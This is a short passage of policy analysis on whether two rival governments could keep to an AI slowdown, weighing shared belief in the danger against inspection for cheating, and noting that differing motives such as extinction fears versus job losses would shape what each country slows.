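Belief in the danger can therefore partly substitute for the ability to catch cheats, and vice versa. Leaders wouldn't need inspectors if they were certain that racing would kill them, and even leaders who saw no danger could keep to a slowdown if inspectors were good enough. The two governments currently have neither a shared belief in the danger nor any inspectors. The September announcements didn't give either side a way to measure how fast the other's laboratories are moving.

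The two countries might also want to slow AI development for different reasons, such as fear of extinction in one and fear of unemployment in the other, and those reasons would affect what each country slowed. A Chinese official who wanted to protect taxi drivers would limit driverless taxis, which would not delay a laboratory whose model was training its own successor.
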